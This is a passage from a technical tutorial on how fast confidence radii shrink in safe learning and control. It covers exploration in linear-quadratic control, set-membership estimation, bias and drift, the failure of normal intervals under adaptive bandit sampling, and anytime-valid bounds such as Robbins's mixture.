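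In the earlier example of the machine with two inputs, with output noise s = 1, suppose the learner first makes ten runs at (1, 0) and ten at (0, 1), then settles on equal inputs and makes 1,000 runs at (1, 1). The eigenvalue of V_n in the direction of equal inputs rises to 2,010, but the eigenvalue in the direction of the difference between the inputs stays at 10, however many more runs the learner makes at (1, 1).

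At the one-sided 95 per cent level, the margin for the action (2, 2) is now 0.10. For (4, 0), which has the same total input, it is 1.47, and further runs at (1, 1) will hardly reduce it. This does no harm as long as the learner only needs equal inputs. But if the best action has unequal inputs, or if one input fails, the learner has to rely on the first twenty runs.

Random variation in the inputs usually prevents this. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a probabilistic condition that implies persistent excitation with high probability. The condition requires that, whatever has happened so far, the next combination of state and input has at least a fixed probability of having a component above a fixed size in any given direction. Safety limits restrict how much randomness a controller can add. *Safely Learning to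 Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2019) adds bounded noise to the control inputs and designs the controller to keep the system within its limits for every possible value of the noise.

Varying the inputs is not always enough in a nonlinear system. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, give the example

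x_{t+1} = θ₁f(x_t − 4) + θ₂u_t + w_t,

where f is zero for negative arguments and positive for positive ones, and both parameters equal 1. The input u_t is random between −2 and 2, and the noise w_t is random between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, the state can never exceed 3, so the first term is always zero. The error in θ₂ tends to zero in their simulation, while the estimate of θ₁ never moves from its initial guess.

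The example depends on a function that is exactly zero over a whole region. Polynomials, sines and exponentials cannot be zero over a region unless they are zero everywhere. For systems built from such functions, Musavi and colleagues prove that random inputs are enough and that the least-squares error falls as 1/√T over T steps. The system must also be stable, and the noise and the random inputs must be bounded and not purely discrete.

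### A controller that explores less and less

Feedback control creates the problem of unvaried inputs by itself. In the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the state follows x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + noise, and the controller pays a quadratic cost for both the state and the input. If the controller knows A and B, the best input is u_t = Kx_t for a gain K that depends on them. But a learner that always plays Kx_t sees only

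x_{t+1} = (A + BK)x_t + noise.

A learner that only applies the controller u = Kx can estimate A + BK, but not A and B separately. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, point out that for any Δ, the system with matrices A − ΔK and B + Δ behaves identically under this controller, although its optimal gain is generally different.

The usual remedy is to play u_t = Kx_t + η_t, where η_t is random noise that the learner generates itself. The next state is then (A + BK)x_t + Bη_t + noise. Take the one-dimensional case with K held fixed. The information about A + BK is the sum of the x_t², which grows in proportion to n because the system's own noise keeps the state moving. The information about B is the sum of the η_t². If the learner reduces the exploration variance as τ²t^(−1/2), this sum is about

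τ²(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n) ≈ 2τ²√n.

With system noise of standard deviation s, the standard error of B̂ is therefore s/√(2τ²√n), which is proportional to n^(−1/4). Halving the radius takes sixteen times as many steps, instead of four times as many at the n^(−1/2) rate. The estimate of A converges at the same slower rate as B̂, because the learner obtains it by subtracting B̂K from an accurate estimate of A + BK.

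The exponent in the exploration variance comes from minimising regret, the total control cost beyond that of the best controller chosen with full knowledge. Suppose the variance falls as t^(−c), with c between 0 and 1. The exploration noise adds regret proportional to its variance at each step, or about n^(1−c) over n steps. The information about B also grows as n^(1−c), so the squared error at step t is about t^(−(1−c)). The resulting error in the gain adds regret proportional to this squared error, or about n^c in total. The two totals balance at c = 1/2, where both are about √n. Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can improve on this order of regret, contrary to an earlier conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible.

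Wang and Janson (2020), in *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control*, derive the constants as well as the rates for an algorithm of this kind. They find that the product of the total regret and the variance of the estimate of B tends to a constant, so halving that variance means doubling the regret. If the exploration noise never fades, the estimation error again shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), but the regret grows in proportion to n.

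A learner that computes its radius from V_n automatically accounts for the slower rate. In 1,000 simulated runs by Wang and Janson, the 95 per cent regions built this way had close to their stated coverage. A learner that instead put n into the square-root formula would get a radius that is far too small. With s = τ = 1 and 10,000 steps, its radius for B would be 0.0196 while the standard error is 0.071, so its interval would cover B only about 22 per cent of the time.

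The slow rate matters less in ordinary operation than in emergencies. When the input stays close to Kx_t, the next state depends almost entirely on A + BK, and Wang and Janson show that the prediction error falls as n^(−1/2) however quickly the exploration fades. An emergency manoeuvre uses an input far from Kx_t, and its effect depends on B alone, so the learner predicts that effect much less accurately than its routine behaviour.

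### Faster rates under bounded noise

Set-membership estimation uses a hard limit on the noise in place of a normal quantile. Suppose each measurement of θ has an error of at most w in either direction. Then θ must lie between y − w and y + w for every measurement y. The intersection of these n intervals runs from y_max − w to y_min + w, where y_max and y_min are the largest and smallest measurements, and it is certain to contain θ.

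If the errors are uniform between −w and w, the expected gap between y_max and y_min is 2w(n − 1)/(n + 1). The interval of θ values that remain possible then has an expected half-width of 2w/(n + 1), which shrinks as 1/n. At n = 100 this half-width is about 0.020w, while 1.96 standard errors of the mean come to 0.113w. The Cramér–Rao bound does not apply here because the range of possible measurements depends on θ. A single measurement near the edge of that range rules out many values of θ, but averaging gives it the same weight as any other measurement.

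The rate depends on how often the noise comes close to its limit. Among n measurements, the noise value closest to the limit is roughly ε away from it, where ε is the distance for which each measurement has a 1/n chance of falling within ε of the limit. For uniform and truncated normal noise, this chance is proportional to ε, which gives the rate 1/n. If the density falls linearly to zero at the limit, the chance is proportional to ε² and the rate is only 1/√n.

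Li and colleagues proved the first such rates for linear dynamical systems, where each state depends on earlier noise. The diameter of their set falls as 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors. On a linearised model of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics, the set was smaller than a 90 per cent least-squares confidence region and shrank faster. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the result from cube-shaped noise limits to any convex shape. Musavi and colleagues prove the 1/T rate for their class of nonlinear systems and observe it in simulations of a pendulum and a drone.

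These results require a tight value for w. If the engineers use a larger value ŵ, the half-width of the interval tends to ŵ − w instead of zero. Overestimating w by 10 per cent makes the interval slightly wider than the normal one at n = 100, and three times as wide at n = 1,000. An underestimate is worse, because the set may then exclude the true value. Li and colleagues also give a method that learns w from the data. The smallest limit consistent with the data never exceeds w, so they add a margin that shrinks as 1/T.

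Normal noise has no finite bound w, and the set as defined here does not converge. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (2026) adapts the method to unbounded random noise, but the guaranteed rate at which its set shrinks is only 1/√n for n samples. Engineers can therefore count on the 1/n rate only if the noise has a known physical limit.

### Slower rates for unknown functions

The learner may know only that the output is a smooth function of the input, without a formula that has just a few unknown parameters. To estimate the function at a point, it can average the measurements within a distance h. If n inputs are spread evenly over d dimensions, about nh^d of them fall within that distance, so the noise error is of order 1/√(nh^d). The function also varies within that distance, which adds a bias of order h if its slope is bounded. Setting the two errors equal gives h = n^(−1/(d+2)), and the total error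 falls at the same rate.

If a function of d inputs has a bounded first derivative, the radius shrinks as n^(−1/(2+d)). This is n^(−1/3) for one input and n^(−1/8) for six, so with six inputs, halving the radius takes 256 times as much data. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that no estimator achieves a better rate for every function of this kind. If the function has m bounded derivatives, the rate improves to n^(−m/(2m+d)), which approaches n^(−1/2) as m grows. In linear regression, the number of inputs does not affect the exponent, because measurements at any input help estimate the same parameters.

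### Errors that more data do not remove

Averaging does not remove a systematic error. Suppose the machine's sensor biases every measurement of θ downward by 0.1σ, and the learner uses the one-sided radius 1.645σ/√n. The machine then breaks its limit in 26 per cent of learning series at n = 100, 64 per cent at n = 400 and 99 per cent at n = 1,600. More data make the learner less safe because the interval shrinks around the wrong value.

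If the engineers can bound the systematic error, they can add the bound to the radius:

r_n = 1.645σ/√n + 0.1σ.

The radius now cannot shrink below 0.1σ. If the sensor is accurate after all, with θ = 2 and σ = 1, the ceiling on the input never rises above 4.76, whereas it would approach 5 without this limit.

A wrong model has the same effect. Suppose the true mean output at input u is 2u + 0.1u², but the learner assumes a straight line through the origin and takes all its measurements at input 1. Its slope estimate converges to 2.1 and its input ceiling to 4.76. The true mean output at that ceiling is 11.8, which exceeds the limit of 10, and further runs at input 1 would never reveal the error.

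Drift produces a floor as well, because old measurements go out of date. Suppose θ may change by up to v per run and the learner averages its last m measurements. Noise contributes z_p·σ/√m to the radius. The average measurement is about m/2 runs old, so drift contributes up to vm/2. The sum is smallest at m = (z_pσ/v)^(2/3), where it equals

1.5 · (z_pσ)^(2/3) · v^(1/3).

With σ = 1, v = 0.001 and the one-sided 95 per cent quantile, the best window is about 139 runs, which gives a radius of 0.21. Reducing the drift by a factor of eight would only halve this minimum radius.

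The learner may not know whether the dynamics are drifting. Wang and Janson suggest testing for drift with a prediction region, a set that should contain the next state with 95 per cent probability if the dynamics are linear and constant. A state outside the region is evidence of a change, although about one state in twenty will fall outside it even when nothing has changed.

### Radii for balls of probability distributions

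In some problems the unknown is a whole probability distribution, such as the distribution of demand or wind gusts. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the decision with the best worst-case expected cost over all distributions in a ball. The ball is usually centred on the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observations probability 1/n. How fast its radius can shrink depends on how the designer measures distance and on what the ball has to contain.

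The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much two distributions differ, and it compares the probabilities they give to the same outcomes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that a KL ball around the empirical distribution is a poor confidence set when the true distribution is continuous. Every distribution in the ball must give positive probability to each observed value, but a continuous distribution gives every single value probability zero. The ball therefore contains the true distribution with probability zero, whatever its radius.

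A KL ball whose radius falls as 1/n can still give a useful bound on a mean. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses the approximation that a small KL ball of radius δ lowers the worst-case mean by about √(2δ) standard deviations. Setting δ = z_p²/(2n) makes this shift z_p·σ/√n, the ordinary confidence margin, so a radius that falls as 1/n corresponds to a margin that falls as 1/√n. The approximation simplifies the paper's reinforcement-learning algorithm. The learning error falls as n^(−1/2), but for a fixed δ the approximation leaves an error of order δ that more samples do not remove.

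Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution can contain continuous distributions, and if its radius is large enough, it contains the true distribution with any chosen confidence. The largest expected loss over the ball is then an upper confidence bound on the true expected loss, whichever decision the user picks.

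This broad guarantee requires a large ball. With n observations scattered through a d-dimensional space, a typical point is about n^(−1/d) from the nearest observation, and the mass of a continuous distribution must move at least that far. For d above 2, the radius therefore falls only as n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, ask less of the ball. It need not contain the true distribution, only some distribution for which the true parameter would be the best choice. They take the smallest ball that achieves this with probability 1 − α. For a form of linear regression with d coefficients, the square-root LASSO, their radius in units of distance is

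λ = (π/(π − 2)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d))/√n.

The dimension now enters only through the quantile, which is the same as in the Bonferroni box. At α = 0.05, going from 10 coefficients to 1,000 raises the quantile from 2.81 to 4.06. Halving λ takes four times as much data with either number of coefficients.

The smaller ball covers only the parameter the designer calibrated it for. If the designer later adds a safety limit that depends on another feature of the distribution, such as the frequency of extreme gusts, the ball may contain no distribution with the correct value of that feature. The designer then has to calibrate a new radius or use a larger ball that contains the true distribution.

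## What the normal approximation assumes about the data

The radius z_p·σ/√n has its stated coverage only if the errors are independent with finite variance, σ is known or estimated well, and the model is correct. Unless the errors are themselves normal, the sample must also be large enough for their average to be close to normal. The choice of inputs must not depend on earlier outcomes. A safe explorer always violates this condition because it uses past measurements to decide which inputs to try next.

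### Independence, variance and the model

Positively correlated errors cancel less than independent ones when averaged. Suppose each error on the machine has correlation 0.5 with the next one, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, halving each time. The variance of the average is then about 3σ²/n, so n measurements give the same precision as n/3 independent ones. A learner that uses 1.645σ/√n breaks the limit in 17 per cent of learning series instead of 5 per cent. Multiplying the radius by √3 brings the rate back to 5 per cent.

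If all the errors in a learning series share a component, such as an offset left by the sensor's calibration, no fixed multiplier helps. Within that series, the offset acts like the biased sensor in the previous section, and taking more measurements does not remove it.

If the noise has infinite variance, the error in the average shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2). For example, if the chance of a measurement error larger than x falls only as x^(−1.5), the error in the average shrinks as n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. For Cauchy noise, which has even heavier tails, the average of a million measurements is no more accurate than one measurement. A sample standard deviation that keeps growing with n is a warning sign of infinite variance.

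Using the wrong σ is less serious, because it makes the radius too small or too large by the same factor at every sample size. A wrong model is as serious as a shared offset, because more data corrects neither.

### Why small risks need far more data

The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent errors is approximately normal, but not how many are enough. Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen answered this in the early 1940s. Let F_n be the distribution function of the standardised average, and let ρ be the mean of the absolute error cubed. Then, for every z,

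|F_n(z) − Φ(z)| ≤ C·ρ/(σ³√n).

Irina Shevtsova showed in 2011 that C = 0.4748 is large enough.

The bound is the same at every z, which makes it weak in the tails. An error of one percentage point is small relative to a 5 per cent risk, but it is a hundred times a risk of 1 in 10,000. Guaranteeing the same relative accuracy for the smaller risk requires a bound 500 times tighter, and therefore 250,000 times as much data.

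Suppose the machine's sensor usually reads slightly high and occasionally far too low, with each error equal to σ(1 − E), where E has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then ρ/σ³ is 2.41. With about 13,000 measurements, the Berry–Esseen bound guarantees that an intended risk of 5 per cent is actually at most 6 per cent. With the same bound, guaranteeing that an intended risk of 0.01 per cent is at most 0.012 per cent takes about 3.3 billion measurements.

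The bound must hold for the worst possible noise, so it overstates the problem for this sensor. The actual risks follow from the gamma distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of exponential variables.

| Measurements n | Actual risk, 5% intended | Actual risk, 0.01% intended |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0% | 0.088% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 0.038% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 0.016% |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | 0.012% |

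In relative terms, the small-risk bound is about as inaccurate after 10,000 measurements as the 5 per cent bound is after 25. If the sensor's rare errors were overestimates instead of underestimates, the actual risks would be lower than intended.

*Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) recommends concentration inequalities for small or irregular samples, because they hold at every sample size. For errors between −w and w, for example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided radius of w√(2·log(1/α)/n) at a risk of α. For uniform noise, this is 2.6 times the normal radius at a risk of 5 per cent but only twice as large at 1 in 10,000. The guaranteed bound therefore adds the least relative width at very small risks, where the normal approximation is least reliable.

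### When earlier outcomes decide what to measure

Statisticians have studied adaptive data collection mostly in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees a noisy reward. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two arms whose rewards are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. For the first half of T rounds, the experimenter picks each arm with probability 50 per cent. In the second half, the arm with the higher average reward so far gets 90 per cent of the rounds.

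Since the arms are identical, chance alone decides which one leads halfway through. Arm 1 ends up with about 70 per cent or about 30 per cent of the samples, each with probability one half, however large T is.

The number of samples an arm gets also depends on the errors in its early rewards. If arm 1's early rewards are too low by chance, it gets few later samples to correct its average, whereas if they are too high, it gets many. Its final average is therefore biased downward by about 0.27/√T. This bias shrinks as T grows, but so does the standard error, so the bias never becomes negligible in comparison.

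Hadad and colleagues call the example "relatively benign", and the overall error rates support this description. An upper bound of 1.645 standard errors above arm 1's average fails in 5.6 per cent of experiments, and the corresponding lower bound fails in 4.4 per cent. But the upper bound fails much more often when arm 1 ends with the smaller share (9.5 per cent) than when it ends with the larger one (1.7 per cent).

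### The Lai and Wei stability condition

In 1982, Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei identified the condition that the ordinary interval relies on, called stability. Let N be the number of samples from one arm after T rounds. Stability means that N/N* tends to 1 in probability for some non-random number N* that grows without limit as T increases. In the two-stage experiment no such number exists, because N/T is near 0.3 in some runs and near 0.7 in others.

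Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, explain why this is the right condition by splitting the standardised error of the arm's average into two factors:

√N(μ̂ − μ)/σ = √(N*/N) · (sum of the arm's errors)/(σ√N*).

Under stability, the factor √(N*/N) tends to 1. Each error in the sum has mean zero given everything that happened before it, even though the learner chose when to sample. Such sums are martingales, and the central limit theorem for martingales requires the conditional variances to add up to a predictable value. Here they add up to N/N*, so stability is exactly the condition required. If N/N* stays random, the limit is generally not normal.

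For regression, Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) state the condition in *Near-Optimal Inference in Adaptive Linear Regression* as the existence of non-random matrices B_n such that B_n⁻¹V_n tends to the identity matrix, where V_n is the information matrix. Least squares converges to the true parameters under a much weaker condition, that the smallest eigenvalue of V_n, λ_min, tends to infinity and the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue grows more slowly than λ_min. So a learner with adaptive data may estimate the parameters well and still compute the wrong confidence radius.

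The machine with one input usually satisfies the condition. If it always runs at its ceiling c/(θ̂ + r_n), the input converges to c/θ, and the information becomes predictable. Low estimates of θ are the dangerous ones, and they also lead to larger inputs, which produce more informative measurements. The problem in the two-arm experiment comes from an abrupt choice between equally good options. A safe explorer with a fixed list of actions can face a similar choice when an action lies close to the limit, because small errors then determine whether the action is allowed.

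Lai and Wei's own counterexample is relevant to control. Suppose a state follows x_{t+1} = θx_t + noise. If θ = 1, the state wanders because nothing pulls it back towards a fixed level. The sum of the x_t², divided by its typical size, then remains random as the sample grows, and the least-squares error is not normal. If θ is between −1 and 1, the usual interval is valid in large samples.

### Under-coverage in bandit data

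Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that the normal approximation fails for common bandit algorithms when two arms are equally good. One is Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm from its posterior distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. Two batches of n rounds are enough for the proof. In the first batch, the algorithm picks each arm half the time, and the standardised difference between the arms, Z, is standard normal at every batch size. For large n, Thompson sampling picks arm 1 in the second batch with probability close to Φ(Z), which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The experimenter sets limits on this probability so that both arms are still sampled. Each arm's share of the samples therefore varies from run to run however large n is, and the least-squares error is not normal even in the limit.

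If one arm is better by a fixed amount, |Z| grows as √n, the selection probability approaches its limit, and the normal approximation becomes valid again. But in the paper's simulations, confidence intervals also contained the true value too rarely when the difference between the arms was small relative to the noise. These simulations used 25 batches, a known noise variance and selection probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

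Khamaru and colleagues found the same pattern with an ε-greedy algorithm, which usually plays the arm with the best average but picks at random with probability ε. They set ε = 0.1, gave both arms a mean of 0.3 and ran a 1,000-round experiment 5,000 times. The distribution of one arm's share of the rounds had two peaks, and that arm's standardised error was far from normal.

In *Thompson sampling*, Han (2026) derived the limiting distribution for tied arms and computed its quantiles by simulation. For two tied arms, the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent quantiles of the standardised error are −2.57 and 1.90, compared with −1.96 and 1.96 for a normal distribution. By interpolation, a nominal 95 per cent interval covers the true mean only about 90 per cent of the time.

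Most of the missing coverage is on one side, so the danger depends on what the learner prefers. Suppose the machine has two settings with equal mean outputs, and the learner prefers whichever appears to produce more. A safety limit on the output requires an upper bound, which fails when an average is too low. These are the errors that adaptive sampling leaves uncorrected. With the normal quantile 1.645, the upper bound fails about 12 per cent of the time instead of 5, and the correct multiplier is 2.20. Khezeli and Bitar's learner has to keep its reward above a threshold, so it would need a lower bound. The correct multiplier for that bound is 1.57, so the normal radius is slightly wider than necessary.

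The multiplier depends on how many arms are tied for best, which the learner doesn't know. Han's values for two to six tied arms are all between 2.17 and 2.20 on the low side, so using 2.20 covers all these cases. But his theorem assumes the gaps between arms stay fixed as T grows, so it doesn't establish what happens when arms are nearly tied.

### Pointwise and uniform coverage

Near-ties cause trouble at every sample size. Any fixed difference between the arms becomes easy to detect as n grows, but for every n some differences are too small to distinguish from a tie. In the two-batch experiment with n = 100 and a difference of 0.1σ, the worse arm leads after the first batch 31 per cent of the time. With n = 10,000 and the same difference, this is very unlikely, but if the difference is 0.01σ, the chance is again 31 per cent.

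*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) requires uniform coverage. An interval has pointwise coverage if its coverage tends to 95 per cent in each possible environment. For uniform coverage, the lowest coverage over all environments must also tend to at least 95 per cent. Without uniform coverage, there is some ε > 0 for which no sample size is large enough to guarantee coverage of at least 95 per cent minus ε in every environment.

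With independent data, estimates that are pointwise normal are usually uniformly normal too, but this is not true of data from standard bandit algorithms. In the 2021 paper's simulations, which used Thompson sampling with no best action, ordinary 90 per cent regions contained the true value too rarely, and longer experiments did not help. Safe learning needs the uniform guarantee because the environment is unknown and there is no way to tell when the sample is large enough.

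### Three repairs

The batch-wise method of Zhang and colleagues uses the fact that selection probabilities do not change within a batch. Given the past, each batch is an ordinary randomised experiment. The analyst computes the difference between the arms, Δ̂_t, separately in each batch. If that batch has n rounds, with N₀ and N₁ samples from the two arms, then

√(N₀N₁/n) · (Δ̂_t − Δ)/σ

is approximately standard normal, whatever the selection probability was. The values from different batches are approximately independent, so their sum divided by √T, where T is now the number of batches, is also approximately normal.

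The method requires large batches, random choices and a minimum selection probability for each arm. That minimum may shrink, but only more slowly than 1/n. The method loses precision when the split of samples between arms varies from batch to batch. If half the batches split their samples evenly and the other half give 95 per cent of them to the same arm, the interval is about 24 per cent wider than the usual formula gives for the pooled data. In return, it stays valid if both arms' rewards drift together from batch to batch.

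Adaptive weighting works round by round. Dividing each reward by the probability of choosing its arm removes the bias, but when that probability is low, a few observations get enormous weights. The 2021 paper by Zhang, Janson and Murphy uses the square root instead. If the learner picks an arm with probability π_t and weights its error by 1/√π_t, the variance that this round contributes, given the past, is

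π_t · (1/√π_t)² · σ² = σ².

The random probability cancels, which makes the total variance predictable, so the martingale theorem applies. In the two-stage experiment, this would widen the interval by about 1 per cent for the arm with the larger share and 7 per cent for the other arm.

The analyst must know every probability π_t, and the paper's main theorem requires these probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum. Hadad and colleagues allow them to fall to zero if the weights meet further conditions, but each arm must still receive an unlimited amount of data. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with batches of 25, the version of Hadad's adaptive weighting they tested produced too many false positives below about 300 observations. The batch-wise method was more reliable at those sample sizes, but adaptive weighting was slightly better at detecting real differences from about 500 observations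 on.

Both methods are hard to apply to safe exploration. An action outside the permitted set must have probability zero, so if it enters the set later, the early rounds violate the minimum probability. A learner that always picks the best permitted action does not randomise, so its action probabilities are all 0 or 1.

Online debiasing does not need the selection probabilities. Khamaru and colleagues start from the least-squares estimate and add a weighted sum of its prediction errors:

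θ̂_OD = θ̂ + V_n^(−1/2) · Σ w_i(y_i − x_iᵀθ̂).

The weight vector w_i may depend on earlier data and the current input but not on the current outcome. With suitable weights, the corrected estimate is asymptotically normal even without stability. The smallest eigenvalue of V_n must grow at least as fast as (log n)². If it doesn't, the learner must collect about (log n)² extra measurements. The intervals can be wider than the naive ones by a logarithmic factor.

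Ying, Khamaru and Zhang (*Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations*, 2023) point out that the remaining bias can disappear slowly. They avoid it by instead choosing the estimate that makes the weighted prediction errors sum to zero. Their confidence region is never smaller than the least-squares region, so the learner loses precision whenever the least-squares region is valid.

### Which algorithms are stable

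A learner can also explore in a way that keeps the ordinary interval valid. UCB-1, a standard bandit algorithm, plays the arm with the highest value of μ̂ + √(2·log T/N). If two arms are tied, the one with fewer samples gets a larger bonus, which tends to even out the counts. According to Praharaj and Khamaru, algorithms of this type are stable if the multiplier of 1/√N grows faster than √(2·log log T), as it does in UCB-1.

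Stability can take many rounds to appear, though. For two tied arms with unit noise, the standard deviation of one arm's share of the pulls after T rounds is, by a rough calculation, 1/(2√(log T)). This is 0.16 after 10,000 rounds and still 0.12 after 100 million.

MOSS and related algorithms reduce the bonus for arms they have sampled heavily. This removes a factor of √(log T) from the worst-case regret and gives it the best possible order. But Praharaj and Khamaru prove that these algorithms are unstable when all arms are identical. Once the multiplier stops growing, a lucky arm can stay ahead for the rest of the experiment. With two arms, the chance that one of them gets at least three quarters of the samples does not go to zero as T grows. It is still unknown whether any algorithm based on such bonuses can be stable and also have the best worst-case regret.

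For Thompson sampling, Han shows that an arm is stable exactly when it is suboptimal or the only best arm. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) restores stability by making the algorithm more optimistic about the arms. An earlier remedy increased the spread of the algorithm's random draws, but this made it play inferior arms more often. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) replaces the condition on sample counts with one on average selection probabilities, which regularised algorithms can control more directly.

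*Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) notes that, in a model with d parameters, an interval for a combination of parameters must widen by a factor of order √(d·log T) unless the sampling rule has some special structure. The paper proposes a stable algorithm for linear bandits with changing contexts, for which the ordinary interval is valid without this factor. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) weakens the stability requirement so that only the part of the information that bears on the chosen target has to become predictable, and verifies this condition for LinUCB, the linear version of UCB.

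These results don't directly cover a safe learner, whose set of available actions changes with its data. Unless its designers can prove stability for their own exploration rule, they need one of the repairs or a self-normalised bound, which doesn't assume normality but gives a wider interval.

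## Bounds that stay valid when checked at every step

The radius z_p·σ/√n has its stated confidence only at a single sample size, which the engineers must fix in advance. But a safe learner usually updates θ̂ after each measurement, recomputes the radius and moves its input to the new ceiling. It therefore relies on a series of intervals, and it breaks the limit if even one of them lies entirely below θ.

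### Why repeated checks raise the risk

Each 95 per cent interval on its own misses θ in 5 per cent of repetitions, but the chance that at least one interval in a series misses is larger. Statisticians calculated this chance for clinical trials, where researchers test the accumulating data several times before the trial ends. The table assumes equally spaced tests and a multiplier of 1.96 at each.

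| Looks | At least one miss, accumulating data | At least one miss, new data at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | over 99.9% |

The middle-column figures for two and ten looks come from lecture notes by Zhang. Those for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks come from Armitage and colleagues (1969), as reported in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. The risk grows more slowly than it would if each look used only new data, because each average reuses all the earlier measurements. Consecutive errors are therefore nearly equal, and misses come in clusters. The machine's learner would still be wrong at only 5 per cent of steps on average, but one miss is enough to break a safety limit.

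If the engineers fix the number of looks in advance, they can use a stricter threshold at each one. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at a level of 1.07 per cent each keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 2.55.

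No fixed multiplier on the standard error keeps a bound valid if it is checked an unlimited number of times. The standardised errors at sample sizes n₁ < n₂ have correlation √(n₁/n₂), which depends only on the ratio of the two sizes. The correlation is 0.1 between 100 and 10,000 measurements, and also between 10,000 and a million, so the errors at these sizes are nearly independent. A long enough run contains arbitrarily many nearly independent errors, and eventually one of them exceeds any given multiplier.

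The law of the iterated logarithm gives the exact size of these excursions. With probability 1,

limsup |θ̂_n − θ|·√n / (σ·√(2 log log n)) = 1 as n → ∞.

The standardised error therefore keeps returning to values close to √(2 log log n), which grows without limit but extremely slowly. This formula gives 1.96 at about 920 measurements and 3 only at about 10³⁹. A multiplier of 3 can still fail much earlier. It fails 0.27 per cent of the time at a single check, but by a rough calculation it fails at least once in more than a tenth of runs of a million measurements. Safe Bayesian optimisation often uses a fixed multiplier of 2. A radius that holds at every step of an unlimited run must shrink at least slightly more slowly than 1/√n.

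### Splitting the risk over time

The simplest repair is a union bound over sample sizes. The learner gives step n its own error probability α_n and makes sure that these add up to no more than α. Since the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, it can use

α_n = 6α/(π²n²).

At n = 100 with α = 0.05, this leaves a risk of about three in a million. The two-sided normal quantile is then 4.67, and for σ = 1 the radius is 0.467 instead of 0.196.

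The multiplier grows only roughly as 2√(log n), so the radius still shrinks to zero. But the multiplier is larger than necessary because the method counts every step as a separate chance for the bound to fail. The averages after 10,000 and 10,001 measurements are almost identical, so a bound that holds for one will nearly always hold for the other.

### Robbins's mixture bound

Herbert Robbins and his collaborators found a way to treat the whole run as one event in the late 1960s. Let S_n be the sum of the first n measurement errors, with σ = 1. For any number s, define

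M_n(s) = exp(sS_n − s²n/2).

Each new error ε multiplies this quantity by exp(sε − s²/2). Given everything that happened before, this factor has mean 1 for normal noise and at most 1 for sub-Gaussian noise. The quantity's expected next value therefore never exceeds its present value, which makes it a supermartingale. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and has no favourable bets.

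Such a gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. If he stops as soon as his wealth reaches 1/α, his expected wealth is still at most 1, so the probability that he ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, and it covers all sample sizes at once because the gambler chooses when to stop.

For a single value of s > 0, the inequality says that with probability at least 1 − α, S_n stays below the straight line log(1/α)/s + sn/2 for ever. Dividing by n turns this into a bound on the average with radius

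log(1/α)/(sn) + s/2,

which never falls below s/2. A small s gives a bound that is tight late and very loose early, and a large s does the reverse.

Robbins avoided the choice by averaging M_n(s) over many values of s. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies. If s has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, the average is

√(ρ/(n + ρ)) · exp(S_n²/(2(n + ρ))).

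Requiring this to stay below 1/α and solving for S_n gives the mixture radius

r_n = √((n + ρ)·log((n + ρ)/(ρα²)))/n,

which the learner multiplies by σ if σ is not 1. With n = 100, α = 0.05 and ρ = 10, the logarithm is log 4,400 = 8.39 and the radius is 0.304. That is about 55 per cent more than the one-time radius of 0.196 and well below the 0.467 of the union bound. To bring its radius down to 0.196, the learner needs about 250 measurements instead of 100.

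In the earlier machine, which needs only an upper bound, the mixture radius lowers the ceiling on the input from 4.29 to about 3.89 at 25 measurements, from 4.62 to 4.39 at 100 and from 4.80 to 4.66 at 400. In exchange, the 5 per cent risk now covers all steps of the run together.

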